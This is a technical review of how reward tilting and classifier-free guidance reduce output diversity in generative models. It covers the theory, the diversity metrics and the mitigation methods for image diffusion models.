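# Diversity loss and mode collapse when generation is steered hard toward a single reward

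## Rewards, guidance strength and what diversity means

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or designs after training on a large collection of examples. Developers usually steer it further toward outputs that people like better, which in most cases means outputs that score higher on a single number. Steering usually raises the score, but steering hard can also make the outputs resemble one another. A model that used to give several kinds of answer then gives mostly one, and the kinds that become scarce may include minority opinions or faces from less common groups. Researchers call the severe form mode collapse. A mode is a distinct cluster of likely outputs (one pose, one joke, one opinion), and in mode collapse the outputs concentrate on one or a few modes although the model covered more of them before. "Model collapse" is a different problem, in which models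 get worse because developers train them on generated data. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) studies that kind of training.

### Models and reward models

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a language model as a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible text. Asking the model a question draws one text from that distribution, and asking again makes another draw. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. Nobody can write down the probability of a given picture, but some pictures come up often and others almost never, so these models also define a distribution. Each prompt has its own distribution. The model before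 anyone applies a reward is called the reference model, or p_ref.

A reward model is a function r(x) that scores each output x with a single number. To build one, developers usually show people two outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network to predict the choice. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, three widely used image reward models, are based on human preferences of this sort, according to *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024). Annotators often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons, and a single score does not show who was in the minority. The score also only approximates what people want, so it can be raised in ways that do not make the output better, which is called reward hacking.

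### Four ways to apply a reward

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's sampler can estimate the reward of the finished output and nudge the step toward a higher estimate. If the reward function is differentiable, the nudge can come from its gradient. If it is not, as with many physics simulations of molecules, the sampler can try several next steps and keep those with higher estimated rewards. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods. Classifier-free guidance is a related method that needs no reward model. The sampler compares its predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The guidance scale ω sets how much, and ω = 1 means no extra guidance.

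Another option is to change the starting noise and leave the denoising alone. Eyring and colleagues generate an image, score it, compute which small change to the starting noise would raise the score, make that change, and repeat for 10 to 50 rounds. With generators that need only one denoising step, this takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. They add a term that keeps the length of the noise vector typical of random noise, and they stop early because the noise that maximises the score may produce an image that scores well due to errors in the reward model.

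The simplest way to steer generation is to select among candidates. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This works with any model and any reward, but it discards n − 1 outputs each time.

These methods can all leave the generator unchanged, but training changes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the model's parameters so that its outputs score well on a reward model fitted to human preferences, usually with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without this penalty, maximising expected reward ends with the model producing only the highest-scoring output, or a handful that tie.

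### The tilted distribution

Methods this different might be expected to produce quite different distributions. To a fair approximation, though, they share one target, the reference model reweighted by reward:

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

This is the tilted distribution. The reward strength λ sets how strongly the distribution favors high-reward outputs. At λ = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as λ grows, high-reward outputs take up a larger share of the probability. Uehara and colleagues build their review around this target, and Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, likewise treat fine-tuning, gradient guidance and best-of-n as competing ways to sample from it.

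For training with a penalty, the tilted distribution is the exact optimum, with λ = 1/β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof for a finite set of outputs. Training seeks the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where E_p[r(x)] is the average reward under p. Write Z for the sum of p_ref(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) over all outputs, the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

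J(p) = (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is largest only when p equals p*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and p* as the posterior.

Tilting the starting noise also works exactly if the generator is deterministic, so that the noise fixes the picture. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* that reweighting the noise by the exponentiated reward of the resulting picture then yields p* at the output. Best-of-n matches p* less closely. In a three-output example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it stays visibly short of the best available trade-off between reward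 and divergence until n is around 50. A softened version, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, approaches p* as n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/n.

### Why small differences in score matter so much

The constant Z is hopeless to compute for a real model. It drops out, however, when one compares two outputs a and b:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)] · exp(λ(r(a) − r(b)))

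GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues state two consequences of this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). Linear gaps in reward become exponential gaps in probability. When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so they keep their original proportions at every λ, and a rare answer stays rare even if it is just as good as a common one.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer, A, B and C, and answers of the same kind get the same reward. We can measure the variety of answers with the effective number, a measure from ecology equal to the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of kind i. A forest with an effective number of 5 is as diverse as one with five equally common species, however many species it contains.

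| | Reward | Share, reference model | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.644 | 0.844 | 0.997 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.155 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.001 | about 2 in a trillion |
| Average reward | | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.9997 |
| Effective number | | 2.45 | 2.27 | 1.55 | 1.02 |

B's score is only 0.1 below A's, a gap that could easily be noise in the reward model given how often annotators disagree. At λ = 10 that gap multiplies the odds in favour of A over B by about 2.7, and at λ = 50 by about 148. Between λ = 10 and λ = 50, the average reward rises by less than 0.016, while the outputs lose nearly all their remaining variety.

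If only C's score changes, to 1.0, the same as A's, C never makes up more than one seventh of the answers, however large λ becomes. A is six times as likely as C under the reference model, and equal rewards leave that ratio unchanged. To be as likely as A at λ = 10, C would need to score about 0.18 higher than A, which is log 6 divided by 10.

The value λ = 10 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, while adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Comparing λ between two studies is therefore of little use unless their rewards share a scale.

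For practical purposes, a mode is lost when its probability is too low for users to see it, even if that probability isn't zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every answer a non-zero probability if the reference model did, and concludes that the penalty rules out mode collapse. The proof is correct, since an exponential is never zero, but it doesn't help a user looking for answer C. A hundred draws from the reference model would almost certainly include C at least once. A hundred draws at λ = 10 would include it about 9% of the time, and at λ = 50 a user could keep drawing for a lifetime without seeing it.

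A trained model can be narrower than its target p* if a neural network of its design cannot represent p*. The discussion so far has left this case out by assuming that training reaches p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses it for rewards that only mark an answer valid or invalid. The paper predicts qualitatively that when λ is large enough, any advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training tends toward a distribution that is nearly always valid and covers few modes.

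In practice, the training method also affects how much diversity is lost. Shin and colleagues trained one fast image generator directly on a reward and, separately, froze the generator and trained a small model to choose its starting noise. With four denoising steps, direct training raised the reward, but image variety and the ImageReward score, which was not the training target, both fell substantially. The noise method also raised the reward, and it kept both variety and ImageReward higher than direct training did.

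### Missing modes, narrowing and shift

"Loss of diversity" can mean at least three different changes, and a model can undergo one without the others.

In the plainest case, missing modes, whole clusters of output vanish or become too rare to turn up, as B and C do in the table. Narrowing is a loss of variety within a mode. For example, a model may still produce both portraits and landscapes while the portraits become near copies of one another. A shift moves the whole output toward one group or view, and it need not reduce variety. If a model that drew nine men for every woman starts to draw six men for every four women, its output has shifted and also become more varied (the effective number rises from 1.38 to 1.96). If it instead went from 80% women to 80% men, the effective number would stay at 1.65, and the change would be visible only in a count of each group.

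The tilt can shift a distribution or narrow it, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the pictures in one mode differ only in brightness, x, which follows a bell curve with mean m and variance σ². If reward rises steadily with brightness, at slope s, the tilt moves the mean to m + λsσ² and leaves the variance unchanged, so the pictures are brighter but just as varied. If reward is instead highest at the mean and falls off as −k(x − m)²/2, the mean stays the same and the variance shrinks to σ²/(1 + λkσ²). With σ² and k both equal to 1 and λ = 10, one eleventh of the variance remains. Real rewards will usually cause some shift and some narrowing.

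*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) applies a related division of diversity, taken from ecology and economics, to text. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. A moderate tilt mostly reduces balance. A stronger tilt also reduces variety, once some category no longer appears in a sample of realistic size.

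### How researchers measure it

Most measures begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an output, such that similar outputs get nearby lists. The standard measure for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, dates from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It takes embeddings of real and generated images from the Inception network, an image classifier, and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each set. With μ for the average, Σ for the covariance matrix (which records the spread), and the subscripts r and g for real and generated:

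FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. FID is the sum of two parts, the first of which grows when the average image moves and the second when the spread changes in either direction, so a poor FID may come from a shift, from narrowing or from too much variation. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, broke down the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, against a standard set of photographs. Almost a quarter of the distance lay along one direction, from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images had mainly shifted toward simplicity. Along another direction, related to lighting, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the averages matched but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. Lee and Kim also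 note that a higher guidance scale improves this model's ImageReward score while FID gets steadily worse.

The Inception Score, from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. A model that repeated one perfect picture per class would get the highest possible score, so the score does not measure diversity within a class.

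Precision and recall measure quality and coverage separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like they could be real, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could plausibly have produced. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) introduced the commonly used versions in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They draw a sphere around the embedding of each real image, reaching to its third-nearest neighbour among the real images, and count a generated image toward precision if it falls inside at least one sphere. Recall is computed the same way with the real and generated sets swapped. They tested this on a face generator held close to its most typical outputs, which made good faces with similar colours, poses and backgrounds. Precision was high and recall was low, which is the pattern one would look for after steering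 hard toward a reward. For another generator, recall on lemons and broccoli was very low even though FID for those classes was quite good.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that precision and recall are not robust to outliers and can fail to detect that two distributions are identical. They proposed density and coverage as replacements. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, then ran six such pairs of measures, including density and coverage, through simple tests with known answers, such as removing nine of ten modes. Every measure failed many of the tests. A change in recall is therefore stronger evidence when another kind of measure shows the same change.

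The most common measure of diversity for text is embedding similarity, the average similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers in a set. A higher average means less diversity. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data in which they varied variety, balance and disparity one at a time, and several alternatives beat the average pairwise distance on all three. One weakness of the average is that it barely changes when a model that gives many kinds of answer loses half of them. With k equally common and completely dissimilar kinds, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/k. Going from two kinds to one lowers it from 0.5 to 0, but going from 100 kinds to 50 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

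An effective number halves when the repertoire halves. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends it to outputs that don't fall into distinct kinds. The method puts the similarity of every pair of outputs in a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of outputs, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Identical outputs give a score of 1, and n completely dissimilar outputs give n. For groups with nothing in common, the score is the effective number of groups times a weighted geometric mean of the scores within the groups. Two equally common groups that each score 10 therefore give a total of 20. Losing one group reduces the total to 10, but so does halving the score within each group, so missing modes and narrowing within modes can produce the same score unless the two factors are reported separately. Friedman and Dieng found image generators that covered every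 mode of their training data but were still less diverse than the data.

Any measure of diversity depends on which outputs it compares. Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. A language model that gives each story request its own fixed plot has almost no per-prompt diversity but plenty across prompts. The tilt acts on each prompt's distribution separately, so its direct effect is on per-prompt diversity. Answers to different prompts grow alike only if the reward favours the same features for every prompt, such as a certain tone or kind of lighting.

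## Raising the guidance scale in image diffusion models

Image generators built on diffusion models nearly always use classifier-free guidance, and many let the user set the guidance scale ω. Raising it makes pictures look sharper and follow the prompt more closely, but it also makes pictures from the same prompt look more alike. The papers that introduced the two main kinds of guidance both presented guidance as a way to trade variety for quality. Researchers have since worked out when during sampling the variety disappears, and several have found ways to keep more of it.

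### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, a developer mixes pictures with random noise, from a trace to almost pure noise, and trains a neural network to predict the noise in each mixture. At each step of generating a picture, the sampler uses the network to estimate the remaining noise and removes a little of it. Generators take anywhere from one step to hundreds.

The predicted noise is the score multiplied by a known negative factor. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy pictures, so a small step along it makes a noisy picture more probable. If the network receives a class label or prompt c, its output gives s_cond, the score among pictures that fit c. Without c, its output gives s_uncond, the score among all pictures.

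### Classifier guidance

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, produce better but less varied pictures when their random input is kept close to its typical values. Diffusion models had no comparable control, since scaling up the score or adding less noise during sampling only made the pictures blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced one in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They trained an image classifier on noisy pictures so that it could estimate p(c|x), the probability that picture x belongs to class c, at every denoising step. The sampler then added the gradient of log p(c|x), multiplied by a number called the classifier scale, to each step.

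The first experiments scaled the classifier's gradient in a model that received no class labels. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the final pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and produced pictures that did. Multiplying the gradient by a constant k has the same effect as raising p(c|x), the classifier's probability of class c given picture x, to the power k. A large scale therefore favours the pictures to which the classifier assigns the highest probability of the intended class.

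Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Model | Classifier scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | none | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
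| With class labels | none | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the model with labels, precision rises with the scale while recall falls by half. FID is best at the middle setting, where recall is already down by 0.11. A developer who tuned the scale for FID alone would therefore lose a good deal of coverage without noticing.

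### Guidance without a classifier

The classifier was a nuisance, because it had to learn from noisy pictures and no ready-made one would do. It also raised a doubt about the results. FID and the Inception Score both rely on an image classifier, so steps along a classifier's gradient might improve the scores by fooling a classifier, without improving the pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier altogether. They trained one network for both jobs by randomly withholding the class label during training. Withholding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse. At each sampling step they computed both scores and moved beyond s_cond, away from s_uncond:

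guided score = s_cond + (ω − 1)(s_cond − s_uncond)

The difference in brackets is a classifier gradient in disguise. By Bayes' rule, log p(c|x) equals log p(x|c) − log p(x) plus a term that does not depend on the picture. Taking gradients gives ∇ log p(c|x) = s_cond − s_uncond. Guidance therefore adds ω − 1 times the gradient of log p(c|x) to the ordinary score. For finished pictures that is the gradient of a tilted distribution,

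p(x|c) · p(c|x)^(ω−1)

in which the ordinary conditional model is the reference model, log p(c|x) is the reward and λ is ω − 1. Ho and Salimans write w for ω − 1, so their w = 0 means no extra guidance.

The same algebra explains the odd second row of the table above, where guidance lowered precision and slightly raised recall. In theory, using a classifier scale of 1 on a model without labels only turns it into the ordinary conditional model (ω = 1), so there is no reason to expect a loss of variety.

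The reward favours pictures that clearly belong to their class. Suppose one picture of a malamute has p(c|x) = 0.99 and another, which could pass for a husky, has 0.5. The tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.23 at ω = 1.3 and by about 85 at ω = 7.5, even though the second may be a good photograph of a malamute.

### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

Guidance does not sample exactly from this tilted distribution, because it applies the reward to noisy pictures at every step as well as to finished ones. The target can also be written as p(x) · p(c|x)^ω. For a partly denoised picture, the correct weight is the average of p(c|x)^ω over the finished pictures it might become. Guidance instead averages p(c|x) first and then raises the result to the power ω. The two weights are equal at ω = 1 but differ above it.

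Guidance undervalues noisy images that could still turn out very well. For example, suppose one noisy image is equally likely to become a finished image with p(c|x) of 0.9 or 0.1, and another is certain to become one with p(c|x) of 0.5. Both average 0.5, so guidance gives them the same weight, but at ω = 7 the correct weight for the first is about 31 times that for the second.

The networks add a further discrepancy because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two learned scores need not be the gradient of any classifier. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, cite several theoretical papers that reject the tilted-distribution reading and call it a popular misconception. Some methods correct the mismatch by running and reweighting many samples, but Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Guide Your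 Diffusion Model*, consider them often impractical at large scale. In their summary of the literature, ordinary guidance moves samples toward the modes of p(x|c). The tilted distribution therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

### The first sweep over guidance scales

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures at each of a range of guidance scales, up to w = 4. Some of the results are:

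| w | ω | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID was best at w = 0.1 for the small images and w = 0.3 for the larger ones. The Inception Score, which does not measure variety within a class, was still rising at w = 4, the highest value tested. The method used no classifier gradient, so the trade-off was not a by-product of fooling a classifier. Lost variety does not account for all of the rise in FID at higher w, because strongly guided images also had saturated colours, and a shift in colour raises FID too.

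Text-to-image models are commonly run at a guidance scale well above the one that gives the best FID. Galashov and colleagues used w = 7.5, or ω = 8.5, as the hand-picked baseline for their text-to-image model. Compared with no guidance, this scale raised the CLIP score, a measure of how well a picture matches its caption, from 0.278 to 0.306, but worsened FID from 24.7 to 31.2. Ho and Salimans had earlier warned that lost variety could do harm in deployed models where the data underrepresent some part of the population, and had asked whether a method could raise quality without reducing variety.

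### Three stages of lost variety

Most earlier theory assumed that the pictures for one prompt form a single bell-shaped cluster, so it could not describe the loss of modes. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) allow several clusters and find that guidance acts differently early, midway and late in sampling.

The model is much simpler than a real image generator. Pictures of all kinds together follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Pictures for one prompt follow a Gaussian mixture, made up of round clusters with centres μ_k, shares π_k and the same variance σ² < 1. A noisy picture at time t is (1 − t) times a picture plus t times noise, and sampling runs from t = 1 down to t = 0. The sampler adds no noise along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the result. The theorems about modes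 cover two clusters equally far from zero, one more common than the other.

Near t = 1 the noise blurs the clusters together, and all that remains visible of them is their weighted mean, μ̄ = Σ π_k μ_k. To a first approximation,

s_cond ≈ −(x − (1 − t)μ̄)

s_uncond ≈ −x

and putting these into the guidance formula gives

guided score ≈ −(x − (1 − t)ωμ̄)

Guidance at scale ω shifts the sampler's early target from the correct value, the weighted mean of the modes μ̄, to ωμ̄. Jin and colleagues prove that early in sampling, guided samples are on average closer to ωμ̄ than unguided samples from the same starting noise. Suppose the common mode lies at +1 with a 70% share and the rarer one at −1 with 30%. The weighted mean is 0.4, so at ω = 7.5 the early target is 3, which is on the common mode's side and three times as far from zero as that mode. The early pull therefore works against the rarer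 mode, whereas with equal shares the mean would be zero and the pull would favour neither.

As the noise falls, the space divides into basins, regions from which the sampler ends up in one mode or the other. Guidance barely favors either mode at this stage. At every ω, some region still leads to the rarer mode, and that region does not shrink as ω grows. Guidance only speeds up movement within a basin. But any point kμ̄ with k > 1 is also surrounded by a zone from which samples go to the common mode, and this zone widens as k increases. Strong early guidance carries samples toward such a zone, so few reach the rarer mode's basin.

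The proofs establish that these regions exist but don't give their size at a given ω. The link between the two stages, that a larger ω acts like a larger k, is argued but not proved. The analysis therefore explains why rare modes should lose pictures but cannot predict what share they lose.

In the last stage each sample is close to the centre of its mode. The conditional score pulls it toward that centre with a strength of 1/σ², and the unconditional score has a strength of only 1. The guided pull is

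1/σ² + (ω − 1)(1/σ² − 1)

which exceeds 1/σ² whenever σ is below 1. Two samples in the same mode therefore end up closer together than they would without guidance. With σ² = 0.25 and ω = 7.5, the pull rises from 4 to 23.5. If guidance did sample the tilted distribution exactly, the variance within the mode would drop from 0.25 to about 0.04. Early guidance thus causes missing modes, and late guidance causes narrowing.

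### Tests on real generators

Jin and colleagues tested the early effect with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". When guidance was strong throughout, or only early, most pictures had large windows and cool, uniform colours. Layouts and colours varied more when guidance was weak early and strong late. To test the late effect, they partly denoised one starting noise, added small random disturbances, and then finished the pictures, which showed a futuristic city with flying cars. When they raised guidance for the late steps, the cars came out almost identical, and the mean squared difference between pictures was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 under weak guidance throughout. Both results fit the theory, but each comes from a single prompt.

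Their larger comparison fits this pattern less well, because diversity did not decline steadily as guidance increased. With ten network evaluations per picture, the diversity score under constant guidance was 1.07, 1.10, 1.11 and 1.08 at ω = 3, 5, 7 and 9. This may be because more of the pictures were malformed, and malformed pictures can differ greatly from one another. The ImageReward score fell from 0.89 to 0.22 over the same range.

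### Guiding less at the start and the end

If the damage happens early and late, guiding mainly in the middle should help. Jin and colleagues tried a schedule in which guidance rises, peaks midway and falls again. At ω = 9 and ten evaluations, it raised diversity from 1.08 to 1.22 and ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.93 compared with constant guidance. At ω = 3, where constant guidance still worked well, the schedule raised diversity only slightly and lowered ImageReward from 0.89 to 0.86.

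Using more evaluations also narrows the diversity gap between constant guidance and the schedule. With 20 evaluations at ω = 9, constant guidance scored 1.20 and the schedule scored 1.23. Much of the schedule's benefit at ten evaluations therefore came from preventing the errors that strong guidance causes when the steps are large.

In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed a simpler schedule called interval guidance, which applies guidance only during a middle stretch of sampling. Galashov and colleagues tuned it for 64 × 64 ImageNet images and got an FID of 2.11, compared with 2.40 for the best constant scale and 4.46 without guidance. The best constant scale was w = 0.25, while the best interval setting was w = 0.95 for the middle 60% of the time range, which is more than twice as much guidance in total. The improvement therefore came from the timing rather than from less guidance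 overall.

Galashov and colleagues trained a small network to set the guidance weights, leaving the image model itself unchanged. They added noise to a real picture, partly removed it with guidance, and compared the result with the same picture at the lower noise level. The network learned the weights that made the two match best. These weights can vary over the course of denoising and with the class or prompt. This lowered FID to 1.99 on ImageNet. The learned weight was zero throughout for the prairie chicken class and highest for the paintbrush class, so using a single scale for every class gives some classes guidance they do not need.

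On the caption task, learned weights lowered FID from 31.2 to 18.0, but they also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, from 0.306 to 0.295. When the researchers added the CLIP score as a reward, it returned to 0.306, but FID rose to 28.4, so most of the improvement was lost.

### Choosing better starting noise

When sampling adds no fresh noise, the starting noise determines which mode a picture reaches, so a remedy can also act before the first step. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) look for starting noise on which guidance has a weaker pull. For a given starting noise, they predict the finished picture in one step, once with the prompt and once without, and call the distance between the two predictions U. Across 1,000 prompts, those with a higher average U tended to give less varied pictures, with a rank correlation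 of −0.4.

The DivIn method aims to draw the starting noise from a distribution proportional to exp(−τU) times the usual Gaussian density. This is also a tilted distribution, with −U as the reward and τ as the reward strength, but this tilt increases variety. In practice, one small update is enough. It moves the noise toward lower U, pulls it back toward typical values and adds fresh randomness. Sampling takes about 3% longer.

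They compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open generator, with ten pictures for each ImageNet class. The Vendi score, an effective number, could therefore reach at most 10:

| Method | Recall | Vendi score | Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guidance | 0.503 | 4.27 | 0.833 | 16.70 |
| Particle guidance (samples repel one another) | 0.502 | 4.40 | 0.835 | 17.52 |
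| CADS (noise in the encoded prompt) | 0.528 | 4.38 | 0.832 | 16.36 |
| Interval guidance | 0.564 | 4.59 | 0.826 | 15.53 |
| DivIn | 0.569 | 4.69 | 0.825 | 16.16 |
| DivIn and interval guidance | 0.576 | 4.73 | 0.825 | 15.88 |

DivIn and interval guidance each raise recall by about 0.06 and lower precision by less than 0.01. Li and colleagues describe DivIn as a separate source of variety that adds to the other methods, but the last row only weakly supports this, because combining the two methods scores barely higher than using either alone. Under the three-stage theory, both methods weaken the early pull toward the mean, so they may be recovering many of the same pictures.

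Raising τ to 1 increased recall to 0.607 but lowered precision to 0.807. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, with four pictures per prompt, DivIn raised the Vendi score only from 1.80 to 1.86, while interval guidance reached 1.96.

### Making samples repel one another

Particle guidance makes several pictures at once and pushes them apart during sampling. This often leaves visible flaws, which *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya, 2026) attributes to the repulsion pushing each picture away from the distribution the model learned, even when the pictures in the batch are already different enough.

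Vinograd and colleagues' alternative, EDDY, uses circulating forces, which move individual samples but leave the overall density unchanged. They prove that if the samples start out independent, these forces keep them independent, and the batch is no more varied than before. EDDY therefore starts from negatively correlated noises, although each one taken alone is still ordinary random noise. Once the samples depend on one another, the circulating forces can spread them out, but can also shift the distribution of each sample. On three generators, EDDY gave better image quality than two repulsion methods at matched levels of diversity. Part of its diversity comes from the sampler's large steps, and Vinograd and colleagues caution that this part may disappear with a finer sampler.

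Making the pictures in a batch differ more from one another does little for rare modes if each picture keeps its original distribution. In a synthetic test with five equally common modes, five independent samples cover 3.36 modes on average, and perfect spreading could cover all five. But if a mode has a share of only 1%, a batch of four independent pictures includes it 3.9% of the time, and spreading can raise that to at most 4%, so showing the mode more often requires changing the distribution.

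Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, apply the repulsion inside the network. Their feature self-guidance acts during the first fifth of sampling, when a picture's layout forms. It pushes apart the internal features of all the pictures in a batch at the second of the 57 processing blocks in FLUX.1-dev, an open generator. It then passes the features through that block again, which brings them back toward values the network can use, and blends the two versions. Adding random noise to the half-finished pictures had corrupted them, while adding it to the features left the pictures mostly intact.

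Bhat and colleagues' method raised the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, from 2.77 to 3.57 for batches of eight. The match with the prompt fell slightly, from 32.43 to 32.05, and the time per picture rose from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds. Interval guidance reached only 2.88 on this generator, so its success on the older model does not carry over to every model. A slower method, which generates 128 candidates and keeps a varied set of eight, scored 3.61 and took 4.55 seconds. Bhat and colleagues note that their method may inherit the biases of the model it runs on.

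### Generators with only a few steps

Guidance schedules need several steps to act on, and many fast generators have four or fewer. Developers make these generators by distillation, training a fast model to imitate a slower one. Distillation can itself reduce variety. *STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which the average perceptual distance between pictures of the same prompt was 22% lower after distillation.

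STRIDE adds noise to the network's internal features in a single pass, confining it to the directions in which each picture's features already vary most. On the one-step generator FLUX.1-schnell, with ten pictures per prompt, this raised the Vendi score from 2.79 to 3.27. The match with the prompt improved too, but a score that predicts human preference fell from 0.293 to 0.283. Adding noise without restricting its direction made the pictures more alike.

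Yadav and colleagues conclude that STRIDE balances diversity and quality better than comparable methods. On the one-step generator, whether this holds depends on how quality is measured. CADS, which adds noise to the encoded prompt, reached a higher Vendi score of 3.43 and kept the preference score at 0.291, but matched the prompt less well. CADS failed badly on a four-step generator, where many of its varied pictures no longer fitted the prompt, while STRIDE still gave a moderate gain.

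### Whether guidance mainly removes bad pictures

A defender of guidance can reply that the lost variety was mostly not worth having, because an imperfect generator's variety includes malformed pictures and pictures of the wrong thing. Dhariwal and Nichol's pictures of corgis support this. Many did not look like corgis at a classifier scale of 1, but they did at a scale of 10. With the same change in scale, the model's FID over all ImageNet classes improved from 33.0 to 12.0.

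The best FID scores also occur with some guidance, although an accurate model should score best without it. Galashov and colleagues infer that guidance corrects errors in the learned model. In Zhao and Schwing's experiments with artificial data, guidance pushed samples away from the boundaries between classes, where examples of different classes mix and the model has the most trouble learning them. The need for correction varies on real data, though. Galashov and colleagues found that constant guidance did not improve FID for 64 × 64 pictures of celebrities' faces.

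The fall in recall does not prove that the model has lost diversity among its good pictures. Recall measures the share of real pictures that fall inside spheres drawn around the generated ones. A malformed picture far from the other generated pictures gets a large sphere, which may contain many real pictures. Removing that malformed picture can therefore lower recall even if all the good ones remain.

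Two other results are harder to reconcile with the defence. If guidance only removed bad pictures, FID should improve and then level off. In Ho and Salimans's sweep it improved briefly and then worsened, rising at 64 × 64 pixels to more than 14 times its unguided value. Saturated colours may account for some of the rise, but in that case guidance is distorting pictures, not just removing bad ones. The second result comes from methods that restore variety. If the missing pictures were mostly bad, these methods should lower precision sharply. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, interval guidance and DivIn recovered a good deal of recall and hardly changed precision.

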